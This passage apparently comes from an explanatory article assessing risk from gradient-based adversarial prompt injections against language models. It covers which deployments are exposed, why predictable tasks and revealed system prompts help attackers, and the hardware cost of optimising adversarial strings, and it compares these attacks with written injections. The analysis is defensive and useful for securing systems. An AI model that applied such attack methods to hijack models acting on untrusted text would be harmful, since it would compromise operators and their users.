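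Operators who run an unmodified open-weight model and let it act on text from strangers are the most exposed to gradient-based attacks, because attackers can optimize against the same model instead of relying on transfer. Training the model to resist injections doesn't remove this risk, as *Claudini* showed with Meta-SecAlign-70B. Private fine-tuning may help, but only some kinds stop adversarial strings optimized on the original model.

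Predictable tasks increase the risk. A system that screens job applications or reviews advertisements uses the same instructions for every document, so an attacker who can guess them can rebuild most of the input and optimise a string for it. Revealing the system prompt or the exact format of tool results also leaves the attacker with less to guess.

Larger open models are harder to attack this way, but it is still possible. Fu and colleagues needed three 80-gigabyte GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights alone would fill more than six such GPUs. However, it uses only about 23 billion parameters per token, so evaluating a candidate string could take less computation than on Llama. An attacker could rent the hardware for a few days and keep using the resulting string for as long as the operator keeps the same model.

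Vendors of closed products face a similar risk if they have released a close relative of the model they use, as Mistral apparently had. They also face it if their services reveal enough about the model's output probabilities to guide a search, as Google's training service did until 2025. The damage depends on what the model's output can trigger. A chatbot that can't load outside addresses or use tools has no direct way to send a conversation to an attacker, even if an adversarial string completely controls its reply.

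For operators that rely on a closed model with no closely related open-weight model, written prompt injections like those found on websites and in Gray Swan's competition are a greater threat than gradient-based attacks.
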